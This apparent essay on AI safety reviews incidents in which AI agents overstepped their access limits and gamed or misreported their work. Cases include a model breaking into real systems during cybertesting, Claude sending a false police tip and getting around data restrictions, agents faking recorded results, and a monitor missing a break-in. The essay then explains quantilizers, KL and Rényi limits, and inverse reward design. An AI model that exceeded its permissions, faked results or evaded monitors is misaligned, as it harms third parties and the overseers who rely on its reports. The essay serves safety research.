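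Anthropic attributes these cases of real harm to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that the systems are real. It looked for the source of the biased reasoning in training and found no single cause. The bias appeared in training transcripts but didn't become more common during training, which suggests that the reward didn't directly encourage it, though the reward's role in the harm is unknown.

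The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. The company rated the impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the break-ins.

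In one case that Anthropic disclosed, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. Anthropic had told it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site's records marked the tip as spam and that nobody forwarded it to the police. Anthropic described most of the October cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make this less likely. Such a change could work whether or not a faulty reward caused the behaviour.

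### Growing severity or timely correction

This history may show that severity grows with capability. In ten years, the worst known case went from a burning boat in a video game to a break-in at a real company, which required agents to find previously unknown software flaws. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. The pattern fits the argument by Marklund and colleagues that catastrophe comes from competence.

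As models became more capable, companies also gave agents far more access to real systems, turned off safeguards to measure what the models could do, and searched harder for misbehaviour. Newer models don't always misbehave more often. In the coding tests, more capable models generally cheated more, but Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. When Anthropic recreated elements of the break-ins in simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

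Expected harm is how often a model misbehaves multiplied by the typical damage when it does. If the rate of misbehavior falls from 80% to 30% but the typical damage grows 2.7-fold, expected harm stays about the same. There is strong evidence that more capable models can do more damage, but the evidence on how capability affects the rate of misbehavior is mixed, and developers can evidently reduce that rate.

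OpenAI stopped training the model mainly responsible and locked away its parameters, and Anthropic notified the organisations its models had harmed. These are real successes, and they can be read as reassuring signs that people noticed every case and could correct it. But we only know about the cases that somebody noticed, so it is more useful to look at how long noticing them took.

OpenAI's agents left their first message for one another on 12 May, and one of the company's teams saw such activity late that month. The Next Web reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert about it on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. Anthropic's earliest break-in happened in January and was discovered in August, after a first search missed it. The Philadelphia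 police learned of the July tip in October.

Agents can also make themselves harder to catch. They faked the recorded result of some action in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined. The agents were running small tests of a way to fool the scoring program, and METR found no sign that they meant to fool people. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the Mythos 5 break-in, the monitor missed the break-in because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated.

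Discovering a stolen password after a few weeks is bad but tolerable, because the owner can replace it. If an agent on the power grid had loosened the safety thresholds, the first sign might be a blackout. As a correction, OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that judge how an agent completed a task and reward it for stopping when the task is broken. This should help with similar cases, but OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

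### What a record without catastrophes can show

None of these cases was a catastrophe. How much reassurance that offers depends on the number of trials and on how similar they are to what comes next. Suppose that each trial independently has probability p of ending in catastrophe. The chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

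(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a grid company would need about 300 years without a catastrophic blackout to show that the yearly chance of one was below one in a hundred. Ten years without one would be weak evidence, since that would happen 90% of the time even if the chance were exactly one in a hundred.

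AI companies can run far more trials than that. Anthropic's widest search for break-ins covered about 481 million transcripts. If none ended in catastrophe, the rule gives an upper limit on the risk of about one in 160 million per transcript. But most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do serious damage. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. For those transcripts alone, the limit would be one in 47,000, more than 3,000 times higher.

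The trials must also be independent. The 1,200 agents exchanged messages, so one agent's discovery could send hundreds of others in the same direction, and they can't be counted as 1,200 separate trials. If the agents in a group all succeed or all fail together, the group counts as one trial, and one trial without a failure leaves an upper limit of 95% on the failure rate.

Catastrophes that nobody notices weaken the record further. If people detect only a fraction q of them, the limit rises from 3/n to 3/(qn). In the coding tests, monitors built from language models caught 42% to 65% of cheats on the multi-file tasks. A detection rate of 42% makes the limit 2.4 times as high. A sudden blackout would be hard to miss, but if no reviewer can see a harm, q is zero and the record sets no limit.

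The most doubtful assumption is that future trials will resemble past ones, because each new model follows a different policy, often with more access and more skill. If the density ratio between the new policy and the old one never exceeds R, the limit on the new policy's risk is 3R/n, where n is the number of clean trials of the old policy. In the earlier example of an agent that makes 100 choices, R could reach about 14,000, so even 141,000 clean trials of the old policy would give a limit of about 30% for the new one. If the new agent can do something that the old one never could, R has no upper bound, and the old trials set no limit on the risk from that new ability.

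## Keeping the agent close to trusted behaviour

Developers can build a limit on the density ratio into the agent itself. They start from a familiar or trusted base policy, such as the way experienced engineers run the grid, and limit how far the agent can depart from it. Suppose the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a blackout, and the agent can make no outcome more than a thousand times as likely as it is under the base policy. The agent's chance of causing a blackout is then at most one in a thousand. This bound doesn't require anyone to specify blackouts as a harm, so it also covers harms nobody has thought of, as long as the base policy rarely causes them.

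### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, proposed an agent of this kind and called it a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. An agent that maximises its profit might well cause one. A quantilizer instead ranks the base policy's possible actions by learned reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1%, a rough version could draw 10,000 trading plans from the base policy, score them, and carry out one of the ten best at random.

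With q = 1 the quantilizer copies the base policy, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches the highest-scoring option that the base policy could ever take. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the property that makes the values in between useful. Let D(a) be the probability of option a under the base policy and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The top options have a total probability of q under the base policy. The quantilizer divides their probabilities by q, so that they add up to 1, and gives every other option zero. So Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. If c(a) is any cost that is never negative, it follows that

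Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's. If the cost is 1 when there is a blackout and 0 otherwise, this bounds the probability of a blackout. With a base chance of one in a million and q = 0.1%, the quantilizer's chance is at most 0.000001 / 0.001, or 0.1%. The agent never uses the cost function, so the same 1/q bound holds for every harm at once.

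Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee of this kind. To maximise expected score while raising each option's probability by a factor of at most 1/q, an agent should raise the best option's probability as far as it can, then the second best's, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. Best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000 has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.1%, a factor of 1,000, though it distributes probability differently among the options.

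The agent has to rank whole plans, because small risks add up. If a quantilizer makes a fresh choice every day and each choice carries a 0.1% risk of a blackout, the risk of at least one blackout over a year is 31%. The bound also assumes that an option does the same harm however often it is chosen. A trade that does no harm when one trader in a thousand makes it could crash the market if an agent makes it all day.

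#### Benefits that the reward leaves out

The bound on harm doesn't by itself protect the total value of what the agent does. Carey splits the true reward into the part the learned reward captures and a hidden part it misses. If the hidden part is never positive and averages at least −k under the base policy, the quantilizer's true value is at least its learned value minus k/q. But the hidden part can be positive, because people also do good things that nobody rewards. If it can be as high as +c, the guarantee falls by a further c × (1 − q)/q.

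For example, suppose that in 99.9% of cases the engineers' unrewarded habits are worth one extra point, and in the other 0.1% they do hidden damage worth 999 points. These effects average out to zero, so the engineers' record looks fine. A quantilizer with q = 0.1% might pick exactly the damaging cases and lose 999 points every time. The base policy therefore has to do little harm in total, even if its benefits make up for the harm. If the hidden benefits have no upper limit, Carey shows that only pure imitation has any guarantee.

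Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately poor reward, such as how far a hopping robot leans forward when the aim is for it to travel. Agents that maximised the poor reward did badly on the true one in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. But the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two of the tasks, including a pinball game, the only task that met the theorem's assumptions. The theorem describes an exact quantilizer, while Carey's were neural networks trained to copy the best-scoring recorded runs, so copying errors may have hurt their performance more than the better examples helped it.

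### What a KL limit allows

Developers of language models usually penalise or limit KL divergence instead. This restricts only the average logarithm of the density ratio, so a rare outcome can become much more likely while adding surprisingly little to the divergence.

Let h be the chance of a harm under the base policy and p its chance under the new one. Merging all outcomes into "harm" and "no harm" can only lower the KL divergence, so a policy that stays within a limit of B nats must satisfy

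p × log(p/h) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − h)) ≤ B

For h = one in a million and p = 0.76, the first term is 0.76 × 13.54 = 10.29 and the second is 0.24 × (−1.43) = −0.34, which add up to 9.95. For p = 0.77, the total is 10.10. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows a one-in-a-million harm to become about 76% likely. A policy can reach this figure by causing the harm 76% of the time, in the same ways that the base policy would, and otherwise behaving as the base policy does when it doesn't cause the harm.

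A quantilizer at q = 0.1% never has a KL divergence above log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, but limiting KL divergence to the same 6.9 nats without quantilizing still allows a 55% chance of harm. To keep the chance down to 0.1%, the limit would have to be about 0.006 nats, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

A safer base policy helps much less under a 10-nat limit than it does with a quantilizer. If the base policy's chance of harm falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, the 10-nat limit still allows a 39% chance of harm, while the quantilizer's bound falls a millionfold, from 0.1% to one in a billion.

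These are worst cases, and an agent has no reason to use its whole KL allowance on harm unless harm goes with a high score. Under a KL penalty with weight β, the best policy multiplies each outcome's base probability by exp(r̂/β), where r̂ is the learned reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the learned reward varies over a range of at most W, no outcome becomes more than exp(W/β) times as likely, so the penalty does limit the density ratio. But this limit is useful only when W/β is small. In the grid example, loosening the thresholds raises the score by about 30 points, which with β = 1 multiplies the odds of loosening them by e³⁰, or about ten trillion.

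Some theorems about KL penalties avoid this problem by assumption. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, prove that a learner can do nearly as well as the best penalised policy even if none of its candidate functions matches the true reward. But their learner gets a noisy reading of the true reward after every action. Their bound also depends on the best candidate function's largest error over all situations and actions, which one overlooked blackout could make enormous, and their algorithm needs to know that error in advance.

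### Heavy-tailed errors

KL limits are weakest when the learned reward has heavy-tailed errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential function of x. They prove that if scores under the base policy are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy stays within the limit and reaches the target on average.

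The proof uses a new policy that reaches extreme scores slightly more often than the base policy. Suppose the base policy scores above t with probability 1/t³, and the new policy raises this probability to 10/t but otherwise behaves the same. Since each of these scores is above t, the average score rises by about 10 points or more. The new policy's KL divergence from the base policy is roughly (10/t) × log(10t²) nats. That is about 0.15 for t = 1,000 and 0.0003 for t = 1,000,000, so the divergence shrinks as the scores above t become rarer and more extreme.

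Suppose instead that the base probability is e^(−t), which is a light tail. The logarithm of the ratio is then roughly t, and the KL divergence is about 10 nats whatever t is. Kwa et al. prove that with light tails, a cap on KL divergence also caps the average score, and that the possible gain shrinks to zero as the cap on KL divergence does.

If the errors are heavy-tailed but the true reward is not, a policy can therefore have an enormous learned reward and a true reward no better than the base policy's. The paper calls this "catastrophic Goodhart", though "catastrophic" here means that optimisation achieves nothing, which is much milder than a blackout. But if true losses under the base policy are heavy-tailed, as they may well be for power grids, the same proof with the signs reversed gives policies with almost no KL divergence from the base policy and an arbitrarily large expected loss.

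Quantilizers have a similar problem. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random among options scoring above a threshold, which is in effect a quantilizer. If the errors in the score are independent of the true reward and have much heavier tails, raising the threshold eventually makes the agent no more useful on average than the base policy, though its bound on harm still holds.

#### When light tails are enough

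Another theorem gives conditions under which relaxing the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit: the errors and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. The result can fail without independence. Suppose true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the learned reward is exact except for options within one standard deviation of the average, where it has bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero and have light tails, but excellent options are so rare that nearly all the highest scores belong to ordinary options with large positive errors. Among options whose learned reward exceeds a high enough threshold, almost all have a true value at most one standard deviation above average.

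The team examined the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to find out which case applies in practice. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the smaller model's scores looked like a bell curve, while the larger model's were ambiguous. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores also looked light-tailed.

The researchers then searched for strings that the larger model would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, but the chat model would write it with a probability of about e^(−1340). Writing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. KL limits thus work very well against nonsense that the base policy would essentially never produce, but much less well against an act with a one-in-a-million probability, which is about e^(−13.8).

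This is moderately reassuring about these two models, but the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and the later gibberish attack on a Skywork model produced far more extreme scores. Light tails also don't prevent overoptimisation, which Gao and his co-authors found in their own reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those models depend on the true reward. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

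### Limits on large ratios

A family of measures called Rényi divergences fills the gap between KL divergence and the largest density ratio. For a new policy π, a base policy π₀ and an order α above 1, the divergence is

log(Σ π(o) × [π(o)/π₀(o)]^(α − 1)) / (α − 1)

As α approaches 1, this divergence becomes the KL divergence. As α grows, the largest ratios count for more, and as α goes to infinity, the divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio, which a quantilizer caps. The table gives the highest chance that each kind of limit allows for a harm with a base chance of one in a million.

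| Measure | Limit of 6.9 nats | Limit of 10 nats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL divergence | 55% | 76% |
| Rényi divergence, order 2 | 3.2% | 15% |
| Rényi divergence, order 10 | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| Logarithm of the largest ratio | 0.1% | 2.2% |

A limit on the Rényi divergence of order 2 also restricts how much heavy-tailed scores can inflate the average. If the scores have standard deviation σ under the base policy and the limit is B nats, the average can rise by at most σ × √(e^B − 1), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. This is 1.3σ for 1 nat and 148σ for 10 nats. No such formula exists for KL divergence, because scores with a 1/t³ tail have a finite standard deviation, yet a KL limit still allows their average to rise without bound.

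Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove a bound that depends on how heavy the tail is. They assume that the chance of a score at least t away from the average is at most 2 × exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some constant K. A bell curve has θ = 2, and values below 1 allow heavy tails. For any order above 1, the bound on the gain in average score grows roughly as the limit to the power 1/θ. With θ = 1/2, for example, doubling a large limit about quadruples the bound. They also show that, for such tails, the gain from best-of-n sampling grows slowly with n, roughly as (log n)^(1/θ).

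The difference comes from how much each limit lets the policy favour very high scores. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, an option that scores nine points above another gets about 8,100 times the boost. Under an order-2 limit, the best policy never chooses options below some threshold and boosts the rest in proportion to how far they score above it. An option ten points above the threshold gets only ten times the boost of an option one point above. At very high orders, all options above the threshold get the same boost, and the policy becomes a quantilizer.

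The team tested this on a small language model, using a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model for training and a stronger one as the judge. To create heavy tails, they raised the training scores to powers of up to 10, which exaggerates extreme scores without changing the ranking. The judge's scores rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but generally rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. The team saw a similar pattern when they repeated the gibberish attack on the Skywork model with penalties of order 2 and 4.

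A Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same two policies. Since Zhang and colleagues gave all penalties the same weight, the Rényi penalties were at least as strict on any given policy, and some of the stability may come from staying closer to the base policy. The theorem also limits only how far the learned reward can rise, and a small rise can still come with a large true loss. The figures in the table are more useful for an unforeseen harm.

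### How much optimisation to allow

Despite these limits, Marklund and colleagues prove that some optimisation of a poor reward can be better than none, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Their base policy is a uniform random choice among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing specific about the world or the true reward. The agent picks a distribution over policies that maximises λ × (expected learned reward) − (KL divergence from the base), where λ is the optimisation pressure. If there is some chance that the policies in the base truly differ in value, then for any amount of information about the true reward, even a hundredth of a bit, there is a learned reward with no more information than that, and a value of λ, for which the agent does better than the base policy.

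For small λ, the change in true value is approximately λ times the covariance between learned and true values across the policies in the base. Any learned reward that tends to rank better policies higher therefore helps at first. In a made-up grid example, the base policy leaves the software alone half the time, makes a useful repair just under half the time, and loosens the thresholds one time in a million. The true values of these actions are 0, 1 and −1,000 points, but the learned reward gives them 0, 1 and 3.

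| Optimisation pressure λ | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of loosening the thresholds | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.001% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.01% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.08% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.6% | −4.8 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 4.2% | −41 |

The best setting is near λ = 2, and the agent does serious damage well before it reaches one nat. A quantilizer with q = 50% does better than any row of the table. It drops the option of doing nothing, loosens the thresholds two times in a million, and earns 0.998. But a quantilizer with q = 0.1% loosens them one time in a thousand, which cancels the entire benefit.

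The theorem doesn't show where the best setting is. Developers could find it in this example only because they know the true values. In practice, they would watch the learned reward, which keeps rising, or test the agent on outcomes they can judge, where they could easily miss a loss that happens once in ten thousand tries. The theorem also guarantees only that some suitable reward exists, so a particular reward function might do harm from the start.

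### When the base policy is itself a prediction

So far the base policy has been one that people trust. In language models, it is usually a network trained to predict what people would write. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that using such a predictor in place of a trusted policy can ruin the protection.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Training keeps the divergence from the trusted policy to the imitative model small. This ensures that the model gives a decent probability to whatever people do, but not that it gives a very low probability to what they never do. Suppose the engineers never loosen the thresholds, and a model that imitates them does so 1% of the time. The divergence from the engineers to the model is only 0.01 nats. If an agent behaves exactly like the model, the divergence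 from the agent to the model is zero, but the divergence from the agent to the engineers is infinite, because the agent sometimes loosens the thresholds.

To examine whether more data would solve this, Cohen and his co-authors analyse an ideal learner with unlimited computing power. It considers every computer program that could predict the engineers' actions, gives a program of n bits an initial weight proportional to 2^(−n), and updates these weights by Bayes' rule as it watches. This method, called Solomonoff induction, favours simple explanations without ruling out any that fit the data.

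#### Why a new event is an opening

1. Pick a simple event that has never happened, such as demand on the grid passing 50 gigawatts.
2. For each program that predicts the engineers, there is another that makes the same predictions until demand passes 50 gigawatts and afterwards predicts actions that maximise the learned reward.
3. The second program is longer than the first by some number of bits, Δ. The extra code describes the event, the reward, a target for how much reward to get, and a search for actions that reach it.
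4. Until the event happens, both programs have predicted everything equally well. The second therefore keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first, however much data the learner has seen.
5. When demand passes 50 gigawatts, the imitator gives a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to the reward-maximising behaviour. An agent can switch to that behaviour at a total cost of at most Δ bits, and it never has to pay again.

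The theorem shows that for any simple event that hasn't yet occurred, there is a nearly optimal policy whose KL divergence from the trusted policy is small and doesn't depend on how long the agent goes on acting. Concluding that such a policy is dangerous requires the further assumption that near-maximal learned reward is bad. That assumption is plausible for an agent that could get such reward only by taking control of its own reward.

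More data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and it does this extremely slowly. The complexity of the simplest new event still to come provably grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Similarly, self-driving cars keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Whether the KL divergence is small in practice depends on Δ. If the extra code takes 100 bytes, Δ is 800 bits, or 555 nats, far above the 10 or 20 nats that might be allowed for a conversation. But an agent allowed 0.01 nats per step would accumulate 555 nats in 55,500 steps, which a grid agent might take in a few weeks. A quantilizer over whole plans is much less exposed, because with q = 0.1% it can raise the probability of the switch by at most a factor of 1,000, and 2^(−800) × 1,000 is still negligible.

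The paper also considers limiting total variation distance, which measures how much probability the agent has moved between options. This is worse than limiting KL divergence, even when the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted policy. A limit of 1% lets the agent give 1% probability to any act, including one that the trusted policy would never take. A finite KL divergence at least rules out any act that has zero probability under the base policy.

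#### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The model wrote the student's side of a conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. The agent earned more reward when a separate classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. It had a KL allowance of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, measured against Mixtral as the base policy. The researchers had first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but they couldn't find a setting that allowed learning and still constrained the agent once it had found a high-scoring strategy.

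With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing as the teacher. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave its empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of its allowance on the first few empty turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the allowance. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more scored replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it could only partly establish this pattern.

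GPT-3.5-turbo then compared the transcripts in pairs. It rated the plain Mixtral teacher better than the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of pairs and better than the 20-nat agent in 88.7%. It rated the 10-nat agent better than the 20-nat agent in 82.3% of pairs, and the plain teacher more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat agent in 96%.

Making an event certain when the model gives it a probability of one in 22,000 moves the agent about 10 nats from the model. The authors doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent again and again after a student says something like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the model but further than that from the people the model imitates. When the conversations were made longer under the same total limit, empty replies stayed about as frequent for the 10-nat agent and became more frequent for the 20-nat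 one. A low average divergence per token can therefore be misleading, since the agent may have made one large change at the start.

The experiment involved a few training runs and a harmless failure. It supports the claim that an agent can, with little penalty, push an imitator into a simple pattern and keep it there. It doesn't test whether there is generally a simple way to get near-maximal reward, and it doesn't include a new event that triggers the switch.

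#### A pessimistic imitator

The proposed repair changes the base policy. The new imitator keeps all the hypotheses about the demonstrators that still have enough weight, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose two hypotheses about the engineers remain:

| | Repair | Wait | Loosen the thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First hypothesis | 60% | 40% | 0% |
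| Second hypothesis | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Pessimistic imitator | 50% | 40% | 0% |

The last row adds up to 90%, and the imitator asks a person for help the other 10% of the time. An ordinary Bayesian imitator that gives the second hypothesis a weight of 10% would loosen the thresholds with probability 0.5%. An agent with a KL limit of 10 nats could then loosen them every time, because doing so uses only 5.3 nats. With the pessimistic imitator, any finite KL limit prevents the agent from ever loosening them.

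If the true description of the demonstrators is among the hypotheses, and the cut-off for discarding hypotheses is below δ times the true description's initial weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true description is never discarded. While it remains, the imitator never assigns any action a higher probability than the demonstrators do, so an agent within B nats of the imitator is also within B nats of the demonstrators. The same inequality works for a limit on the largest density ratio, which would be safer for harms that demonstrators sometimes cause, but only rarely.

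The switching programs are no longer a threat, because when demand first passes 50 gigawatts, the remaining hypotheses give different predictions of what the engineers will do, so the probabilities drop and the imitator asks for help. The drawback is that these requests interrupt people. The theory guarantees that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. Asking with probability 1/√t at step t would satisfy this. By step one million, such an agent would be asking only about once every thousand steps, but it would already have asked about 2,000 times.

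Nobody can run this imitator, because it has to track an unlimited number of programs. The cut-off also has to be lower than the engineers' initial weight, which is about 2^(−1000) if describing them takes a thousand bits, and a cut-off that low keeps a great many odd hypotheses under consideration. Cohen and his co-authors suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of hypotheses, but they are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the important possibilities. A related agent, covered later, applies the same kind of pessimism to its own plans and defers to a mentor.

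### What the base policy has to provide

Staying close to a base policy also limits what the agent can achieve. If the base policy succeeds at a task with probability g, an agent with a ratio limit of R succeeds with probability at most R × g. To succeed half the time, it needs R to be at least 1/(2g). The bound on a harm with base probability h is then h/(2g):

| Base chance of success | Ratio limit needed | Bound on a one-in-a-million harm |
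| --- | --- | --- |
| One in a thousand | 500 | 0.05% |
| One in a million | 500,000 | 50% |
| One in a billion | 500 million | No protection |

The method is therefore useful for tasks that the base policy completes far more often than it causes disasters. Running a power grid slightly better than usual is probably such a task, but curing a disease that has defeated every researcher probably isn't, since a policy that imitates researchers would almost never do it. Cohen and his co-authors accept this limit, and expect their approach to perform somewhat better than humans without causing a catastrophe, but not as well as a superhuman system could. Marklund and colleagues likewise see staying close to a base policy as one way to limit capability, along with stopping training early. They consider it an open problem to reduce the risk without giving up so much capability.

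Developers also need evidence that the base policy is safe. By the rule of three, they would need about three million independent runs without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the chance of one per run is below one in a million. If they could show only the earlier limit of one in 47,000, the bound on the chance of catastrophe for a quantilizer with q = 0.1% would be about 2%.

Runs with no observed harm are weak evidence about harms that nobody notices, and an agent that imitates people also picks up their bad habits. If the engineers loosened the thresholds without anyone noticing in one year out of a hundred, a quantilizer with q = 1% could do it every year and still stay within its bound.

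## Planning against many possible reward functions

Staying close to a base policy limits harm, but it also limits what the agent can achieve. Another approach lets the agent act in unfamiliar ways but replaces the single learned reward with a set of candidates, r₁ to r_k, and has the agent plan for the worst of them. Suppose that for every outcome o, at least one candidate gives a score no higher than the true reward. Then

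min over i of r_i(o) ≤ r*(o)

Averaging both sides of the inequality over outcomes shows that the agent's true value is at least the worst-case value it planned for. This holds even if nobody knows which candidate is right or has described the harm in advance. The inequality's coverage depends on where the candidates come from.

### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, get their candidate reward functions by asking why a designer wrote a particular reward. Designers choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind, so the reward is evidence about what they want, but only as far as those situations can reveal it.

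In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to fetch a pot of gold. She expects it to cross dirt paths and lawns, so she rewards it for reaching the gold quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then comes to lava, which Alice never considered. Her terrain detector returns a meaningless reading for it, so the reward function gives lava an arbitrary score. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through.

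The method writes every possible reward as a weighted sum, w · φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) lists the features of a path ξ, such as how many squares of grass it crosses. If Alice wrote the weights w̃ with a training world M̃ in mind, the probability that w is what she really wants is

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the prior probability of w, and φ̃ is the average feature list of the paths a robot takes in M̃ when it follows w̃. The number β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written, each with its own φ̃. A candidate w therefore gains probability if Alice's reward produces behaviour that scores higher under w than the behaviour her alternatives would have produced.

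A candidate that favours grass becomes less probable, because Alice's reward sent the robot around the lawns. But no path in the training world crosses lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero for every reward she could have written. The weight on lava is therefore always multiplied by zero, and if the prior treats the weights as independent, the evidence leaves that weight as uncertain as before.

#### Using the uncertainty

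An agent that maximises average reward over the candidates ignores this uncertainty, because the average of several weighted sums is the weighted sum with average weights. Suppose the gold is worth 10 points, each step loses 1, and the weight on lava is equally likely to be −20, 0 or +20. A four-step route across one square of lava scores −14, 6 or 26 points, which averages 6. An eight-step detour scores 2 points under every candidate. The agent that maximises the average crosses the lava, while an agent that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

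Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors sample reward weights from the posterior and look for the path whose worst-case reward across the samples is highest. They can pick the worst sample once for the whole path or separately at each step. Picking at each step is more cautious and was much more robust in their tests, because one sample that gives lava a low reward is then enough to steer the robot away from it. With a single pick per path, one sample has to capture the worst case for every kind of terrain.

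Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding the same features to every option doesn't change an ordinary agent's choice, but it can change a worst-case planner's. If designers shift the features so that one option scores zero under every candidate reward function, the planner chooses that option unless another scores higher under every candidate. The team tried measuring rewards relative to the starting state, the average behaviour in training, and the other available paths. Training behaviour worked best. With that reference, the agent falls back on paths like those from training when the candidates disagree, so training behaviour plays much the same role as a base policy.

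#### Results in Lavaland

The team tested the method on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. A robot using the method reliably avoided lava when it had a separate feature for it. The method also worked with two sensors that agreed throughout training but differed on lava, which one registered as the target and the other as grass. A reward based on either sensor fitted the training maps equally well, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors detected.

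A harder version had no lava feature. Instead, each square produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain, and the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. The cautious robot still did well. But all methods did much worse when the reward used the output of a classifier whose only labels were dirt, grass and target. This classifier could label a lava square as a target before any candidate reward function scored it.

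These are toy problems, and larger ones would expose the method's limits. Computing the posterior involves solving a planning problem for each reward the designer might have written, although approximations help. The method also needs at least one candidate reward that is close to the true one. If the robot saw only the colour of each square, probably no weighted sum of colour values would match what Alice wants. The robot's caution also makes it avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, along with the bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key.

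### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models can't usually list the features that matter. Instead, they can train several reward models and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules: take the mean, take the lowest score, or take the mean and subtract a multiple of the variance. With made-up scores from five models and a multiple of one half, the rules give:

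| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest answer | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer that fools four models | 6, 5, 6, 5, −12 | 2 | −12 | −22.6 |
| Answer that fools all five | 6, 5, 6, 5, 6 | 5.6 | 5 | 5.5 |

Ranking by mean score places the answer that four of the five models overrate above the honest one, while both cautious rules reject the overrated answer. No rule rejects the answer that all five models overrate.

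Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one formula. If the policy pays a KL penalty with weight β, the cautious score is

−β × log(average of exp(−r/β))

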